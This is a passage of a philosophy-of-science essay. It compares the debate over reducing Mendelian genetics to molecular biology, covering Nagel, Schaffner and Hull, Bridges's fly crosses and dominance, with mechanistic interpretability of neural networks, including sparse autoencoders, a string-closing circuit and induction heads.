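# The reduction of Mendelian genetics to molecular biology as a precedent for neural network interpretability

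## Basic concepts of genetics, interpretability and reduction

Classical genetics is the science of inheritance that grew out of breeding experiments, from Gregor Mendel's pea crosses in the mid-1800s to the fruit-fly research of Thomas Hunt Morgan's school between 1910 and about 1930. Molecular genetics studies how cells copy and express DNA, and what effects differences in its sequence have. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued over whether molecular genetics *reduced* classical genetics, meaning roughly whether facts about DNA explain what breeders had already found out about inherited traits, or even make the older science dispensable. Most who wrote on the question answered no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, many philosophers still treat that answer as a model for thinking about other sciences.

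The model might apply to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals with it. Researchers look for those mechanisms among the network's internal parts. This raises the question philosophers had asked about DNA and heredity, which is whether an account of the parts explains the behavior of the whole. Few authors have compared the two cases directly, and doing so requires the vocabulary of both fields.

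### Classical genetics

In classical genetics, a *gene* is a unit that parents pass on to offspring and that comes in alternative versions, called *alleles*. Genes lie on *chromosomes*, threadlike bodies in the cell, and a gene's place on its chromosome is its *locus*. Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, so an animal has two copies of nearly every gene. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has four pairs. In 1912 Calvin Bridges, a member of Morgan's group, found a mutant allele on chromosome II that gives flies purple eyes. Lindsley and Grell's catalogue of fly mutants (1972, entry *PURPLE*) lists its locus as 54.5 on the map of that chromosome.

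Geneticists write *pr* for the purple allele and *pr+* for the ordinary, or "wild-type", one. A fly's alleles are its *genotype*, and its observable traits are its *phenotype*. A fly with two copies of *pr* has purple eyes. A fly with one *pr* and one *pr+* has red eyes, as does a fly with two copies of *pr+*, so geneticists call red *dominant* and purple *recessive*. Mendel had found the same pattern in peas. For each of the seven traits he studied, illustrated in a textbook from Jones and Bartlett, the hybrids showed only one parent's form, such as round seeds rather than wrinkled ones.

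Mendel's law of segregation states that the two copies of a gene separate when an organism forms gametes (eggs or sperm), so that each gamete gets one copy. If two *pr+/pr* flies mate, half of each parent's gametes carry *pr*, so a quarter of the offspring should get *pr* from both parents, and the expected ratio is three red-eyed flies to one purple-eyed. His law of independent assortment states that how one pair of alleles separates does not affect how another pair separates. *Meiosis*, the cell division that produces gametes, is the basis of both laws. During meiosis, chromosomes line up with their partners, may exchange stretches with them, and then move apart into different cells.

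Independent assortment fails for many pairs of genes, and the Morgan school learned a great deal from these failures. In 1994, the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters used one of Bridges's crosses as an example. Besides *pr*, it involves *vg*, a recessive allele at another locus that leaves flies with tiny "vestigial" wings. Bridges mated true-breeding flies with red eyes and long wings to flies with purple eyes and vestigial wings. The offspring all looked wild-type, and each carried one chromosome with *pr+ vg+* and one with *pr vg*. He then mated the daughters to purple-eyed, vestigial-winged males, which geneticists call a *test cross*. Because the father can contribute only recessive alleles, each offspring's appearance shows which alleles were in the egg.

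If the two genes assorted independently, the four possible kinds of egg would be equally common, and so would the four kinds of offspring. Macmillan's *Linked genes are inherited together* gives the same expected ratio, 1:1:1:1, for a similar cross of Morgan's. Among 2,839 flies, the expected count is 709.75 of each kind. North Dakota State University's teaching material lists the actual counts, along with those from a test cross in which the mothers carried the alleles in the reverse arrangement.

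| Offspring | Alleles in the egg | Mothers with *pr+ vg+* and *pr vg* | Mothers with *pr+ vg* and *pr vg+* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red eyes, long wings | *pr+ vg+* | 1,339 | 157 |
| Purple eyes, vestigial wings | *pr vg* | 1,195 | 146 |
| Red eyes, vestigial wings | *pr+ vg* | 151 | 965 |
| Purple eyes, long wings | *pr vg+* | 154 | 1,067 |
| Total | | 2,839 | 2,335 |

The counts in the first cross are nowhere near equal. A chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts stray from expected ones, gives 1,764.8, where chance alone would produce a value above about 16 less than once in a thousand experiments. The Morgan school's explanation was that the two loci sit on the same chromosome. An egg mostly receives the combination of alleles that the mother inherited on one chromosome. A new combination arises when the partner chromosomes exchange stretches during meiosis and the break falls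 between the two loci. The share of offspring with a new combination is the recombination rate:

$$r = \frac{151 + 154}{2{,}839} = \frac{305}{2{,}839} \approx 10.7\%$$

Independent assortment would give a recombination rate of 50%. Alleles stay together because they are on the same copy of a chromosome, whatever traits they affect. When the mothers had inherited *pr* and *vg* on different copies of the chromosome, the common and rare classes changed places, which would not happen if purple eyes and stunted wings went together for some physiological reason. The recombination rate in that cross was 303/2,335, or 13.0%, so the estimate varies somewhat between experiments. Morgan's students used such rates to make maps, reasoning that a break is more likely between loci that are farther apart. They set one unit of map distance equal to 1% recombination.

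The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on molecular genetics describes the two stages of this explanation, using a simpler cross. A geneticist first traces the alleles from parents to offspring and then infers from the offspring's alleles how they will look. Neither stage depends on what genes are made of. Bridges would have counted the same 305 flies and drawn the same conclusion if he had thought genes were proteins or had held no view at all. The inference about looks requires only that a difference in the gene makes a uniform difference to the trait when the other genes and the environment stay the same. This condition matters even for eye color. Lindsley and Grell record that purple gives orange eyes in flies that also have the *scarlet* mutation and reddish-brown eyes in flies that have *brown*.

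Breeding experiments therefore did not show what a gene is, how cells copy it, what it does, or how a difference between *pr+* and *pr* leads, step by step, to a difference in the eye.

### What molecular genetics added

On the molecular account, genes are stretches of DNA. A DNA molecule consists of two paired chains of smaller units called nucleotides, each of which carries one of four bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). A pairs with T, and G pairs with C. This pairing explains how DNA is copied, as James Watson and Francis Crick noted when they published the structure in 1953. The chains separate, and new nucleotides pair with the bases on each, forming two double-chained molecules. Occasional pairing errors are one source of mutations.

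To express a gene, a cell first makes an RNA molecule whose sequence corresponds to that of the DNA (*transcription*). The cell then uses many of these RNA molecules as templates for building chains of amino acids, with each group of three nucleotides, or *codon*, specifying one amino acid (*translation*). These chains make up proteins, and what a protein can do depends on the order of its amino acids. A change in the DNA can therefore change a protein, which may visibly alter the organism. Other DNA changes leave the proteins themselves unchanged but alter when, where or how much cells express a gene.

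Molecular biologists have since identified the mutations of the Morgan school, including purple, as differences in nucleotide sequence. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the basic theory of molecular genetics contains no generalizations about how differences in proteins or gene regulation lead to differences in traits, because that depends on development and the environment. The theory therefore explains the causal steps from gene to protein, but biologists have to work out the steps from protein to eye color case by case.

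### Neural networks and their parts

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its *weights* are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which combine layers of *neurons* with *attention heads*. Each neuron computes one number at each token's position, and attention heads carry information from one position to another.

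A *feature* is a property that a network represents internally, and researchers often model it as a direction in the space of activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reasonably object that researchers use the word both for the internal pattern and for the thing it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. They recommend the philosophers' terms *vehicle* for the pattern and *content* for the thing. Genetics has a similar ambiguity, which they do not discuss. "Purple" names both a locus on chromosome II and the eye color by which Bridges found it. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation.

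Single neurons would be the obvious parts to start from, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. The most popular remedy is the *sparse autoencoder* and its relatives. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features,

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i ,$$

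where the $d_i$ are directions and nearly all the coefficients $f_i$ are zero for any one input. The approximation can be costly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put such reconstructions, from a dictionary of 16 million entries, in place of actual activations in GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

After finding candidate parts, a researcher still has to explain what each one does and test that explanation, mainly by intervening on the model. *Ablation* removes a component's activation by setting it to zero or to its average. *Activation patching* replaces it with the activation from another input. For example, if a model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris", a researcher can copy in one component's activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and see whether the output shifts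 toward "Rome". Sharkey and colleagues caution that this finds components that affect the difference between the two prompts but misses those involved in what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

*Steering* adds or strengthens an activation to push the output in some direction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined steering with suppression in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had correctly answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state to reach its answer, at least for this prompt. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

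A smaller example gives a nearly complete explanation by components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One task was to close a string, a piece of text that in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit they found works in two steps.

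1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark (a "quote detector"). Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one (a "quote type classifier").
2. In a later layer, an attention head computes at the last token a weighted average $\sum_j a_j v_j$ over the positions $j$ in the text so far. The detector determines the weights $a_j$, so nearly all the weight falls on the opening mark. The classifier supplies the values $v_j$. The result is therefore positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, and its sign settles which closing mark the model predicts.

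The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that connect them) and 9 edges, each a single nonzero weight. The model still did the task when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit at its average activation, but performance collapsed when they ablated the circuit and left the rest alone. The parts they named are therefore both sufficient and necessary for the behavior. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), works at a finer level, attaching a short verbal description and a score to individual input weights of the quote-detecting neurons.

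These are favorable conditions, however. Gao and colleagues chose the tasks that they interpreted by hand because they seemed simple. The smallest circuits for their set of tasks were about sixteen times larger in ordinary networks with the same general performance than in sparse ones. They also expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

### Three kinds of reductionism

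"Reductionism" covers several claims, so people who disagree about it can easily be arguing about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes ontological, methodological and epistemic reductionism. Its definitions concern organisms, and the counterparts for neural networks below extend them by analogy.

*Ontological reductionism* holds that each organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. It follows that two organisms cannot differ in a biological property without also differing physically. Philosophers say that biological properties *supervene* on physical ones. Almost every biologist and philosopher now accepts this much. A stronger version, that each *type* of biological process is identical to a type of physical process, is more contentious. For networks, the counterpart of ontological reductionism is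 that a model's behavior is nothing more than its weights and the operations performed with them. Two copies with the same weights will compute the same probabilities from the same input. Networks with different weights can also compute the same function. For example, shuffling the neurons within a layer and moving their weights along with them changes the list of weights but not the function.

*Methodological reductionism* is the view that researchers should study biological systems at the lowest possible level and look for molecular causes. An interpretability researcher who took the same approach would begin with weights or single neurons, and turn to larger units or patterns in the model's behavior only as a last resort.

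*Epistemic reductionism* holds that what scientists know about a higher-level domain can be derived from, or explained by, what they know about a lower-level one. In genetics, the higher-level knowledge includes Mendel's laws and Bridges's account of linkage. For a neural network, it would be a statement such as "this model closes strings with the matching quotation mark", and reductionists claim that facts about features, circuits or weights explain why the statement is true.

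The ontological claim that organisms are only molecules does not imply the methodological claim that studying their molecules is the best way to learn about them. Fly chromosomes consisted of molecules in 1912, but nobody yet knew which molecules mattered, so it was more productive to breed flies and count the offspring with different eyes and wings. Missing information is not the only reason to study higher levels. The same encyclopedia entry reports the argument that research conducted exclusively from the bottom up has systematic biases and overlooks features that show only at higher levels.

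The gap is clearer in neural networks, because the low-level information is complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers know every weight of a network, can compute any output, and can intervene anywhere with perfect precision. They liken this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body. Yet researchers do not understand the system, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism". They add that we understand each individual part, but although we know what number each weight multiplies by, we rarely know what job the weight does. They describe what is missing using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers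 fully know a network's implementation and are mostly trying to find its algorithm.

Even together, the ontological and methodological claims do not imply the epistemic one. Suppose that organisms are nothing but molecules and that working from the bottom up is the best policy. Biologists following that policy have identified the purple mutation as a particular change in a particular sequence, but one can accept every molecular finding and still deny that this change explains why 305 of 2,839 flies showed new combinations of traits. Similarly, a full printout of the string-closing model's multiplications would reproduce each prediction without containing the statement that the model matches quotation marks. Gao and colleagues reached that statement by labeling one neuron a "quote detector", which they could do because they had compared its activations with the text being processed. They hope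 that, once researchers have attached such labels, they will be able to read circuits directly from the connections, without data from a particular task. Success on a large scale would count in favor of an epistemic reduction, but whether it happens is an empirical matter and does not follow from what networks are made of.

Nobody in the debate over neural networks, then, has to defend the view that a network contains anything besides weights and operations. The current disagreements are about method and explanation. When critics called interpretability "reductionist", Williams and colleagues replied that explaining something by its mechanism does not require treating the lowest level as the most important or the most real, since mechanisms contain further mechanisms and researchers choose a level to suit their purpose. This reply answers an objection to bottom-up method but leaves open whether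 descriptions at one level explain descriptions at another.

Epistemic reduction comes in two versions. *Explanatory reduction* requires only that lower-level parts explain particular higher-level facts, such as the color of a fly's eyes or a model's choice of quotation mark. *Theory reduction* requires that one theory follow logically from another, with the help of *bridge principles* that link the two theories' terms. It is a much more demanding standard, and the first that philosophers applied to genetics.

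## Nagel and Schaffner on reduction as derivation

Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of theory reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He treated reduction as a kind of explanation, in which a theory from one area of science explains laws already established in another. Like most philosophers of science at the time, he took explaining a law to mean deducing it from other statements.

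Some of these deductions are straightforward because both theories use the same terms, as when Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies. Deduction is difficult when the reduced theory uses a term that the reducing theory lacks. Nagel's main example is temperature, which appears in the laws of gases but not in the mechanics of molecules.

### Nagel's two conditions

For an ideal gas, the Boyle–Charles law relates pressure $p$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ by $pV = kT$, where $k$ is a constant for a given mass of gas. To derive it, Nagel started from the assumption that a gas consists of a great many tiny, perfectly elastic molecules that obey Newton's laws. He added a statistical assumption, that a molecule is equally likely to have any of the possible combinations of position and velocity. Pressure is the average effect of molecules hitting the walls of the container.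 From these premises it follows that

$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3}E ,$$

where $E$ is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules taken together. Temperature does not appear in this equation, so the Boyle–Charles law does not follow yet. It follows at once if one adds that $\tfrac{2}{3}E = kT$. This extra statement is a bridge principle, and Nagel's two conditions for reduction describe what it does:

- *Connectability*: for every term of the reduced theory that is missing from the reducing theory, some assumption links it to terms that the reducing theory does have.
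- *Derivability*: with the help of these assumptions, the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory.

Writing $T_1$ for the reducing theory, $T_2$ for the reduced theory, $B$ for the bridge principles and $\vdash$ for "logically implies", the requirement is

$$T_1,\ B \vdash T_2 .$$

Derivability requires connectability because, with trivial exceptions, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain a term that is absent from the premises. Connectability does not guarantee derivability, since the laws of one theory may not follow from the other even when their terms are connected.

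Nagel denied that $\tfrac{2}{3}E = kT$ is true by the meaning of "temperature", since people can know that their milk is at 10°C without knowing anything about molecules. He thought the statement could be either a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how physicists set out the theory. If they can calculate the energy from something other than temperature, such as viscosity, the statement is a testable factual claim.

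Nagel required more than a valid deduction, because anyone can deduce a law from premises invented for the purpose. The premises need independent support, and a worthwhile reduction should also correct or extend the reduced theory. The kinetic theory of gases does well by both standards. If physicists drop the assumption that molecules have negligible size and do not attract one another, they can derive van der Waals's law, which fits real gases better than the Boyle–Charles law does. The theory also relates the constant in several gas laws to Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. Experiments on heat, Brownian motion and crystals give values for Avogadro's number that agree well.

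Nagel also insisted that we can only ask whether one science reduces to another as the two stand at a particular date. Thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics, but not to the mechanics of 1700. A reduction does not make the reduced theory useless. Even if biology were reducible to quantum mechanics, he wrote, the gene theory of heredity might still be the better tool for studying inheritance. A reductionist of Nagel's kind can therefore consistently support further breeding experiments in genetics.

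### Schaffner's corrected theory

Nagel's schema has trouble with theories that are partly false, because a false law cannot follow from true premises. Hüttemann and Love, in *Reduction*, give the example of Newton's mechanics and special relativity, which predict different momentums for a fast particle, so neither can imply the other. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that a word such as "mass" also changes its meaning from one theory to the next, which would rule out bridge principles as well. On his view, the new theory replaces the old one rather than reducing it.

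Kenneth Schaffner tried to meet both difficulties. Schaffner (1967), in *Approaches to Reduction*, proposed a general model of which Nagel's account and three of its rivals are special cases. A reduction in this model has four steps:

1. Correct the original theory $T_2$ to get a version, $T_2^*$, that makes more accurate predictions.
2. Check that $T_2^*$ is "strongly analogous" to $T_2$, so that it still counts as a version of the same theory.
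3. Link every term of $T_2^*$ to a term, or a combination of terms, in the reducing theory $T_1$. Schaffner called these links *reduction functions*. Each asserts an identity, such as that a gene is a certain stretch of DNA, and scientists need evidence to establish it.
4. Deduce $T_2^*$ from $T_1$, the reduction functions $R$ and a statement $C$ of the conditions that hold in the case at hand.

$$T_1,\ R,\ C \vdash T_2^* , \qquad T_2^* \text{ strongly analogous to } T_2$$

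Schaffner was more lenient than Nagel about what scientists have to derive but stricter about the links. Nagel accepted a one-way link, "if this molecular state occurs, then so does that higher-level one", as long as it allowed the deduction. Schaffner required a one-to-one correspondence, in which each classical term refers to exactly the same things as one molecular expression (Winther 2009, *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*). For "dominance", his expression combined DNA sequences, amino acid sequences and the relation "chemically causes". Winther notes that Schaffner simply assumed that other causes and background conditions would not disrupt this correspondence.

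### The case for genetics in the 1960s

By 1969 Schaffner was claiming, with good reason, that genetics was advancing in the same way as the science of heat had. Identifying genes with stretches of DNA helped to answer questions that breeding experiments had left open, and molecular biologists had recently worked out the genetic code, which matches codons to amino acids. Much of the evidence came from chemistry and X-ray images rather than from breeding, so the identity of genes with DNA, like the link between temperature and energy, was not invented just to make the reduction work.

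Molecular work had also corrected the older theory, much as van der Waals's law corrected the Boyle–Charles law. The Morgan school had usually pictured genes as beads on a string, with chromosomes breaking only between the beads. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer, whose work Schaffner cites, showed in a virus that recombination also happens inside a gene, as one would expect if a gene is a long row of nucleotides.

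The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on molecular genetics describes widespread hope in those years for a complete reduction of biology to physics and chemistry. Schaffner made the more careful claim that the reduction was under way, and that a finished biochemistry would in principle imply a corrected classical genetics.

### What a derivation of Mendel's second law requires

Mendel's second law, independent assortment, needs correcting before anyone can derive it. As Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, point out, meiosis explains the law of segregation, but the discovery that genes sit on chromosomes undercut the second law. The purple and vestigial genes are one counterexample. The corrected law, $T_2^*$, covers only genes on different pairs of chromosomes. If a parent has alleles $A$ and $a$ on one pair and $B$ and $b$ on another, a quarter of its gametes should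 carry each of the combinations $AB$, $Ab$, $aB$ and $ab$. A derivation would need at least these premises:

1. *Reduction function for alleles.* $A$ and $a$ are different nucleotide sequences at the same place on two paired chromosomes, and so are $B$ and $b$ on another pair.
2. *Reduction function for carrying an allele.* A gamete carries $A$ if its DNA includes that sequence.
3. *Copying.* Cells copy these sequences without changing them.
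4. *Separation.* Each gamete gets one of the parent's two copies at each locus, and either copy is equally likely.
5. *Independence.* Which copy a gamete gets from one pair of chromosomes does not affect which copy it gets from another pair.

The rest is multiplication:

$$P(AB) = P(A) \times P(B) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Geneticists count flies rather than gametes, so a prediction about offspring needs two further premises. One is the difference principle, that in a given context the same difference in a gene always makes the same difference to the trait. The other is that all kinds of offspring survive equally well. Bridges's counts show that the second premise can fail. Across his two test crosses, he counted 2,717 flies with long wings and 2,457 with vestigial ones, though segregation alone would give equal numbers. A gap this large would arise by chance only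 about three times in ten thousand. The most likely reason is that fewer vestigial-winged flies lived long enough to be counted.

Exceptions of this sort do little harm to Schaffner's model, which allows for conditions. Premises 4 and 5 are a bigger problem. The conclusion depends almost entirely on them, and they describe how chromosomes move. Neither follows from the basic theory of molecular genetics, which covers how cells copy and express DNA. One could also replace "nucleotide sequences" in premise 1 with "some material or other" and still get a quarter. A fully molecular derivation would have to start from the molecules that pull chromosomes apart and show that 4 and 5 follow. The argument is valid, but until someone does that, DNA contributes very little to it. In *1953 and All That*, Kitcher (1984) considered Schaffner's the most sophisticated defense of reductionism, but rejected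 it and explained inheritance by chromosomes instead.

### Correction or replacement

Schaffner never specified how similar two theories must be to count as strongly analogous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reductionism in biology, Michael Ruse and David Hull argued that molecular genetics was replacing classical genetics, not reducing it. Rosenberg (2001), in *Reductionism in a Historical Science*, claims that nobody has been able to distinguish correcting a theory from replacing it. The distinction matters because reductionists thought science progressed by absorbing earlier theories into more general ones. If scientists derive a new theory instead of a corrected version of the old one, they learn nothing about the old one from the derivation.

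Schaffner replied that molecular biologists had corrected and enriched traditional genetics without radically reanalyzing it. Winther thinks the model cannot produce this kind of correction. The corrected theory has to stay close enough to the original to count as the same theory, and close enough to the reducing theory for their terms to match one to one. When the original and reducing theories are conceptually far apart, meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

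The replacement objection seems weak for Mendel's second law. The Morgan school used breeding experiments and microscope observations of chromosomes to restrict the law to genes on different chromosomes. This required no knowledge of DNA, so the corrected law is still part of classical genetics. Geneticists also still explain crosses as Bridges did, which they would be unlikely to do if they had discarded the theory.

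The objection is stronger for the concept of a gene. Benzer's results implied that the unit that affects a trait is larger than the smallest unit that can recombine or mutate. A reductionist can reply that the classical gene survives as the unit that affects a trait. But a critic can say that nothing in DNA has all the properties the Morgan school attributed to genes, and "strongly analogous" is too vague to settle the disagreement. William Wimsatt, another critic of the model, adds that a long enough series of small corrections amounts to a replacement.

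### Whether biology has laws to derive

Derivation in Nagel's sense also needs laws, and critics doubt that biology has them. Molecular biologists know a great deal about particular genes, enzymes and pathways, but they have no short list of general principles comparable to Newton's. Rosenberg goes further and denies that biology has any laws apart from the theory of natural selection. Biologists mostly classify things by what they do, and natural selection favors whatever works, however it is built. Things with the same function therefore differ physically, and he argues that no strict generalization will hold for all of them.

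*On the Reduction of Genetics to Molecular Biology* (1979) supports the same view with a detailed study of the lactose operon, a group of genes that lets the bacterium *E. coli* digest milk sugar. Geneticists already had the complete nucleotide sequence of two of these genes, so if Nagel's conditions applied anywhere in genetics, they should have applied here. The paper concludes that they do not, so missing data was evidently not the main obstacle. The operon does support *token-token* reduction, in which each particular biological event is identical to some particular molecular event, without any general link between kinds of events.

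Defenders of derivation have two replies. Winther points to theoretical biology, including parts of evolutionary theory, where scientists do state mathematical laws and derive some models from others. *Nagel on reduction*, which uses gases and genetics as cases, keeps much of Nagel's model but replaces strict deduction with a wider range of inferences that allow approximation. The second reply helps more with classical genetics, since the corrected second law is already a statement about probabilities under stated conditions. But it requires deciding how much approximation a derivation can allow, which is as hard as deciding how much correction is too much.

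### Reduction "in principle"

Nobody has derived classical genetics from biochemistry. Schaffner admitted this, and in 1974 he argued that reduction in his sense had been peripheral to the development of molecular biology. In *Reductionism in Biology: Prospects and Problems*, Schaffner (1976) called his model an ideal standard for finished reductions and denied that it described what molecular biologists were trying to do. He added that a research program that followed the model would have missed some of molecular biology's greatest successes, including Watson and Crick's structure of DNA and the discovery of how operons work.

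Hull (1976), in *Informal Aspects of Theory Reduction*, concluded from this that Schaffner was relating timeless reconstructions of theories rather than anything that happens in science. Critics such as Wimsatt asked why a relation that scientists neither seek nor establish should explain the success of molecular biology.

Schaffner's defense was that one theory can imply another whether or not anyone is looking for the implication. This is logically correct, and Nagel had likewise warned that attempting a reduction too early could distract scientists from more pressing work. But physicists actually derived the gas laws, which shows that the derivation is possible. In genetics, the claim that a derivation is possible in principle rests on ontological reductionism, which does not guarantee one. The concession therefore leaves the model intact as a definition of reduction but removes most of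 the reason to think that genetics is an example of it. Schaffner later went further. *The Cheshire Cat Problem and a Return to Roots* (Schaffner 2006) describes sweeping reductions of one science to another as largely a myth.

### A derivation for a neural network

One can try Nagel and Schaffner's schema on a language model behavior called *induction*. If a text contains the token $A$ followed by $B$, and $A$ then comes up again, the model tends to predict $B$. For example, after "Calvin Bridges" has appeared once in a text, the model tends to predict "Bridges" the next time "Calvin" appears, even if the name never came up in training. The strict law, $T_2$, would be that whenever a text contains $A\,B$ and ends in $A$, the model gives $B$ the highest probability.

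In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism for this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no neurons. The mechanism needs one head in each layer:

1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Bridges" now also carries a trace of "Calvin".
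2. An *induction head* in the second layer compares the last token of the text, "Calvin", with these traces. It puts most of its attention weight on the position where they match and raises the score of the token there, "Bridges".

Two bridge principles connect the law with these heads. "$A$ came just before $B$" corresponds to the trace of $A$ in the activation at $B$'s position. "The model predicts $B$" corresponds to $B$ having the highest score, since the model turns higher scores into higher probabilities. Suppose that the induction head puts a share $a$ of its attention on $B$'s position, and that full attention would raise $B$'s score by $c$ relative to the other tokens. Then $B$ gains about $ac$. If $B$ would otherwise trail the leading token by $d$, the model predicts $B$ only when

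$$ac > d .$$

In an attention-only transformer, the steps up to the gain $ac$ hold quite well. Given the attention weights, the final scores are a sum of separate contributions, apart from an overall rescaling, so a researcher can work out what each head adds. The last step, from the gain to the prediction, does not always hold. The strict law cannot be true in general, because a text may contain both $A\,B$ and $A\,C$ before the final $A$, and $B$ and $C$ cannot both be the single most probable token.

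Schaffner's remedy works well here. Let $T_2^*$ be the statement that an earlier $A\,B$ raises the score of $B$ when $A$ appears again. This is close enough to the original to count as a correction, and it follows from what the two heads do. But the premises about the heads are facts about one network's weights, not laws, so a network with different weights would need a new derivation.

Large language models are harder to analyze this way because they have layers of neurons between and after the attention heads. A head's output goes through further nonlinear steps before it affects the scores, so researchers can no longer simply add up the contributions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines whether induction heads explain how models use earlier text to improve their predictions. It presents strong causal evidence for small attention-only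 models but only correlational evidence for larger models with neurons.

The strict law also fails more often in capable models. For example, the text "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Italy is" already contains "is Paris" and ends in "is", so the law predicts "Paris" again, but any competent model predicts "Rome". The corrected law could still be true if induction heads raise the score of "Paris" and other parts of the model outweigh them, but we can no longer predict the model's output from that law alone.

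The links also do not stay one to one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues reported a second kind of induction head in language models with billions of weights. These heads copy whole words by their meaning and also help the models translate. When the researchers ablated the ordinary induction heads, the models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Repeating earlier text therefore depends on at least two mechanisms in these models, one of which also contributes to another behavior.

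## Hull and the early Rosenberg on the many–many relation

Schaffner's model requires a one-to-one match between classical and molecular terms. Hull replied in *Reduction in Genetics* (1972) that many empirical and conceptual difficulties obstruct any systematic inference between the two sciences, and he developed the reply in his book *Philosophy of Biological Science* (1974). The most influential part of his reply is the claim that classical and molecular terms match many to many.

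### Polygeny and pleiotropy

The first Mendelians soon had to give up their natural assumption that each trait has its own gene, as Sterelny and Griffiths recount in their chapter *Mendel and Molecules*. Many genes can affect one trait (*polygeny*), as with human height, and one gene can affect several traits (*pleiotropy*). Hull's example of pleiotropy is a fruit-fly allele that changes both eye color and the shape of the spermatheca, an organ in which females store sperm.

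Polygeny and pleiotropy are relations between genes and traits, and breeders can detect both without any chemistry. Hull's argument is about how the terms of Mendelian genetics relate to those of molecular biology. Even if every trait depended on a single gene, the word "dominant" might still apply to alleles that work in different ways.

### Hull's argument

With "dominant" as the example, the argument has five steps:

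1. Deriving classical genetics from molecular genetics requires a bridge principle for "dominant".
2. Many different molecular mechanisms can make an allele dominant.
3. The same mechanism can make an allele dominant in one context but not in another.
4. A correct bridge principle would therefore have to list all the mechanisms, along with the contexts in which each has this effect.
5. Nobody could use such a principle to derive anything, so the reduction fails.

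Step 2 is easy to illustrate. Suppose that a gene codes for an enzyme that helps to make a pigment, that each working copy supplies one unit of the enzyme, and that the cell makes pigment at a fraction

$$\frac{E}{E+k}$$

of its maximum rate, where $E$ is the amount of this enzyme and $k$ depends on the other enzymes in the pathway. If $k = 0.1$, two working copies give 95% of the maximum and one copy gives 91%. Nobody would see the difference, so the working allele is dominant over a broken one.

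The *mutant* allele can be dominant when cells assemble a protein from four identical chains and a single faulty chain ruins it. In an organism with one normal and one mutant allele, half the chains are faulty, so only $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%, of the assembled proteins work. The organism may well look like one with two mutant copies. At the molecular level, this has little in common with the enzyme case. Sterelny and Griffiths write that reductionists had expected to find one or a few mechanisms behind dominance, and that the antireductionist consensus arose because they did not find them.

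The enzyme also illustrates step 3. If a change elsewhere in the pathway raises $k$ from 0.1 to 1, two working copies give 67% of the maximum rate and one copy gives 50%. The organism with one copy might now be visibly paler, and the allele would no longer be fully dominant, although neither the allele nor its enzyme has changed. Dominance also depends on the trait considered. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele do not normally have sickle-cell anemia, so the allele is recessive for the disease. But their blood contains both normal and sickle hemoglobin, so neither allele is dominant for the protein itself. Context also matters at earlier stages, because cells can make different proteins from one stretch of DNA by splicing or editing its RNA in different ways.

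### Schaffner's replies

Nagel and Schaffner could accept step 3 and add the context to the premises as a statement of conditions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reductionism in biology, a strict deduction needs every factor that makes a difference to the outcome, including some in the environment. An experimenter can hold the rest of the cell constant without knowing what is in it, but someone constructing a deduction has to describe it. Such a description may exist in principle, but the same retreat to "in principle" had already weakened Schaffner's case.

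On step 2, Schaffner answered that it is enough to specify one molecular situation and derive the higher-level fact from that. His later account of dominance, from 1993, has this form. Allele $a$ is dominant over allele $b$ if and only if

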